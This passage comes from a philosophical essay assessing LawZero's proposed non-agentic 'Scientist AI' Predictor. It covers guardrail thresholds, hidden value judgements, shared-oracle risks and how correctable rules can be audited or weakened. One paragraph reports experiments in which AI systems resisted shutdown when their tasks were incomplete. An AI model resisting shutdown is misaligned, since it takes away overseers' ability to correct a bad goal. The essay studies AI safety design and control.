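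Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, gives three reasons why technology has unintended effects. Developers may be careless, they may lack knowledge that no amount of care would have given them, or the outcome may depend on what other people have yet to do. He thinks AI systems are especially prone to the last two problems because they adapt to their surroundings without human help.

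Much of this worry doesn't apply to LawZero's Predictor, which changes only when its developers retrain it. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from people, who may ask unexpected questions and use the answers in unexpected ways.

Van de Poel would not want designers to remove all of that uncertainty. Some chain saws run only while the user presses both the rear handle and a switch above it, which makes it harder to saw off a hand. He thinks the added safety is worth the lost freedom. But if designers rule out every use they didn't plan, people can't adapt a system to their own priorities or step in when it goes wrong. LawZero's suggested ban on public questions about how agents would behave is like the switch. It would make some misuse harder but also block some harmless questions.

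### The same answer in two places

The guardrail in LawZero's design compares the chance of harm with and without an answer, much as Klenk's test for affordances compares people's success with and without an artefact. Both comparisons depend on who is using the system and where, so neither gives a single result for the system as a whole.

Suppose two people ask what dose of a heart drug would be fatal. A hospital pharmacist could look this up anyway, so an answer might raise the chance of a fatal poisoning only from 0.1% to 0.12%. For an anonymous member of the public, it might rise from 0.1% to 0.3%. The log-odds go up by about 0.18 for the pharmacist and 1.10 for the member of the public, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.7 would answer the first and refuse the second, but only if it knew who was asking. A test with pharmacists would therefore show little about what happens when the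 developers open the system to everyone.

An affordance theorist would also want to weigh more outcomes than the guardrail covers. If the system refuses the pharmacist, a patient may get the wrong dose, but the guardrail accounts for this only if its designers listed wrong doses as a harm. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* makes the related point that safety work has to cover how people use a system in practice, because the system includes people and institutions as well as software. The supplier can't test all of this alone, so a hospital that adopts the system shares the responsibility.

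### An honest answer to the wrong question

On the mediation view, even a perfectly honest oracle influences what people ask and how far they defer to it. An instrumentalist might see no harm in that, because deferring to an honest, well-calibrated oracle is sensible, like trusting a good thermometer.

This is a fair reply about the oracle's answers, but it doesn't address the choice of questions. Suppose a hospital asks an honest oracle what each patient will cost next year, and its predictions are always accurate. The staff have good reason to trust the oracle and little reason to wonder whether cost was the right thing to ask about. *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026), which applies Ihde's and Verbeek's ideas to cybersecurity, repeats an older observation that people notice a tool as a tool only when it fails. If the hospital should have asked about something other than cost, the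 accurate predictions would give the staff no failure to notice.

*Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) uses Hongladarom's term "double mediation" for cases where a person perceives a world that a machine has already interpreted. The paper also discusses the criticism that mediation theory focuses on one person with one device and overlooks effects on society. Verbeek has responded by tracing how private experiences turn into shared practices. The criticism matters for oracles because their largest effects may come from many people relying on the same one.

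If a hundred hospitals use different predictors, each with an independent 5% chance of overlooking a certain complication, about five hospitals will overlook it, and doctors elsewhere can alert them. If all the hospitals use the same predictor, the average is still five, but there is a 95% chance that none of them overlooks it and a 5% chance that they all do. If they all do, no hospital will have different results to compare with its own. A test at a single hospital can't detect this problem, so researchers would have to follow many hospitals and record how often their staff still disagree with the predictor.

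The danger also depends on who controls the oracle. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) use the social critic Ivan Illich's distinction between industrial tools, which make people dependent, and convivial tools, which increase people's autonomy and stay under their control. They argue that AI can be convivial as a tool but not as an agent that reduces human autonomy, so they support Scientist AI.

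Illich's contrast is useful, but it concerns dependence and control, and a tool without goals can still make people dependent. O'Neill and colleagues describe tool AI as specialised systems for specific problems, whereas LawZero wants a Predictor that can answer questions about almost anything. If everyone relied on the Predictor and one organisation decided what they could ask, it would be closer to what Illich calls an industrial tool. Two of O'Neill and colleagues' other proposals, governing AI as a commons and turning the leading laboratories into collectively owned non-profits, address this more directly.

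### Where people's judgements enter Scientist AI

LawZero calls its Predictor neutral as well as disinterested. Fornasiere and colleagues know such words can mislead, since they warn that highly capable systems often "entrench existing biases under the guise of statistical objectivity". Whether "neutral" suits Scientist AI depends on the decisions its design leaves to people.

The clearest of these is which events count as harm. One example from Bengio and colleagues is a single actor acquiring more economic, computational or political resources than a specified limit. People who disagree about how powerful a company or a government should be will also disagree about that limit.

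The designers must also decide how much extra risk the whole system may add. A stricter limit makes more of the possible Predictors count as dangerous, so the theorem may offer a weaker guarantee that training will avoid them. For example, the designers might have to choose between a one-in-a-million chance of a Predictor that more than doubles the odds of a disaster and a one-in-a-thousand chance of one that raises those odds by more than a tenth. Bengio and colleagues describe this trade-off without trying to resolve it.

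Somebody also has to decide which statements enter the training data as facts and which as claims, and the boundary isn't always clear. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, but treats a forecast of global warming by 2035 as a claim. Bengio and colleagues say the designers may give some scientific statements a factual meaning, while scientific theories that people communicate remain claims.

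Few people would dispute those examples, but a hospital's records contain harder ones. Suppose no doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes. The Predictor can learn that understaffed clinics miss cases if the designers enter only that no doctor has made the diagnosis, but not if they enter "this patient does not have diabetes" as a fact.

The prior's preference for short theories raises a subtler problem, even though it has nothing to do with what people want to happen. Suppose a theory's weight halves with each extra bit of length, and saying that a drug affects women differently takes ten more bits than saying it affects everyone alike. The longer theory then starts at odds of 1 to 1,024. If each woman's record multiplies those odds by 1.1, the longer theory needs 73 records to become the more likely one. After 20, its probability is still below 1%.

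As Sterkenburg would point out, a preference for simplicity is an assumption about the world. Enough data will correct it, but small groups of patients have less data, so the correction takes longer for them. Designers who use this prior accept the risk of that delay on behalf of those patients, even if they never think about it.

The last decision is who may use the system and what they may ask. Whoever controls access decides, for example, whether a patients' group can ask the Predictor the same questions the hospital asks.

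### Disinterest and value-neutrality

None of these decisions gives the Predictor a stake in what happens. A system has a stake in an outcome if it, or the training that produced it, favours some answers because of the effects those answers would have. A system is free of value judgements only if people could build and use it without ever deciding what matters. So a Predictor could have no stake in any outcome even though its designers had made value judgements at every stage.

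The designers' view of what matters influences the Predictor's training. Bengio and colleagues write that the choice of harms affects only the guardrail and their analysis, but they also require a minimum share of the training to go to questions about those harms. If computing power is limited, this should make the Predictor more accurate on those questions.

Asking twice as many questions about poisoning leaves the best answer to each question unchanged. The extra weight in the double-weighted classifier did change the best answer, so this is still not a preference of that kind. The designers have acted on a value judgement, but the Predictor still has no reason to favour one outcome over another.

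The safety argument depends on disinterest, which is the reason to expect that training won't favour dangerous Predictors. The argument doesn't have to be free of value judgements, and it couldn't be, because somebody chose the harm and the limit that the theorem is about.

The argument's condition that nobody arrange the prior or the data to steer events does not rule out all moral motives. For example, a team might collect more records from understaffed clinics so that the Predictor is as accurate for their patients as for other patients. The team would be improving the evidence for a moral reason, but this need not steer the answers towards any outcome.

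Disinterest has limits because its formal version depends on which outcomes the prior treats as alike. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down one step at a time, partly in response to the Predictor's forecasts. Up and down are mirror images here. A Predictor that respects this symmetry can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it just as strongly towards −5. But it could steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry wouldn't protect people if they had reason to fear 0.

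Fornasiere and colleagues want only the machine to approximate "a disinterested witness". They call human science "rightly situated", and cite Donna Haraway, Helen Longino and Roger Pielke Jr. for the view that acknowledging the position from which people inquire makes science more objective.

The comparison with a witness is a good one, but it also shows a limit of disinterest. A witness with nothing to gain may answer every question truthfully, and the court may still reach an unjust verdict because nobody asked the right question. By the standard LawZero accepts for human science, its designers should be open about the position from which they choose the harms, the data and the prior. If the training works as planned, it will be accurate to call the Predictor "disinterested", but it would be misleading to call the whole system "neutral", because its guardrail is there to favour some outcomes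 over others. Bengio and colleagues call the guarded Predictor "intentionally consequence-sensitive".

### Rules that people can change

LawZero has a strong reply to objections to these value judgements, because every useful system depends on some and Scientist AI would put many of them into rules that people can read. For example, a program can include the rule "Withhold any answer that at least doubles the odds of a fatal poisoning." A regulator can inspect that rule, patients can object to it, and the developers can change it the same day.

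An agent's goals may be much harder to correct than a system's rules, because the agent may have a reason to protect them. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems resisted shutdown when their tasks were incomplete. If capable agents behave this way, people may not get the chance to fix a bad goal. Rules that people can fix should therefore be an advantage under every view in the table, because each view relies on people being able to correct what they find.

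The reply is weaker for judgements that aren't in the rules. Nobody can read through billions of records sorted into facts and claims, and few people could tell what a particular prior implies for a small group of patients. Even a rule that everyone can read may block different answers after retraining, with no change in its wording, because the Predictor may estimate the risk of poisoning differently. Inspectors would have to retest the rule with each new version.

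People also have to agree on what to write. Gabriel and Ghazavi note that explicit moral rules can conflict, though they have the advantage that everyone could know and understand them. The hospital might have one rule against withholding a score that a patient needs to get care, and another against releasing a score that is unreliable for that patient's group. For some patients, it could not follow both. The designers can settle such conflicts using their own moral beliefs, which may be mistaken, or look for principles that the public shares, which are hard to find.

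Rules that are easy to change can also be weakened easily. If an owner thinks the guardrail refuses too many paying customers, they could raise its threshold from 0.7 to 3. The system would then release answers that multiply the odds of harm by up to about 20, rather than about 2. A goal-free system would not resist this change either.

Van de Poel suggests permanently fixing some requirements, such as keeping earlier versions so that people can go back to them and making it possible to find out how and why a system changed. He would leave the meaning of "harm" and "fairness" open, because it depends on the context and may change. This division seems right, but software can't enforce it against an owner who can replace the software, so enforcing it against such an owner takes a law or a regulator.

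The hospital's score shows that making a system open to correction can help very little. The score had no goals and could not resist changes, and its developers could have reconsidered its target at any time. Outside researchers found the racial gap when they got a kind of access that outsiders rarely have. Bengio and colleagues require audits of the rules around the Predictor. How much those audits achieve will depend on whether the auditors get similar access and can publish what they find.
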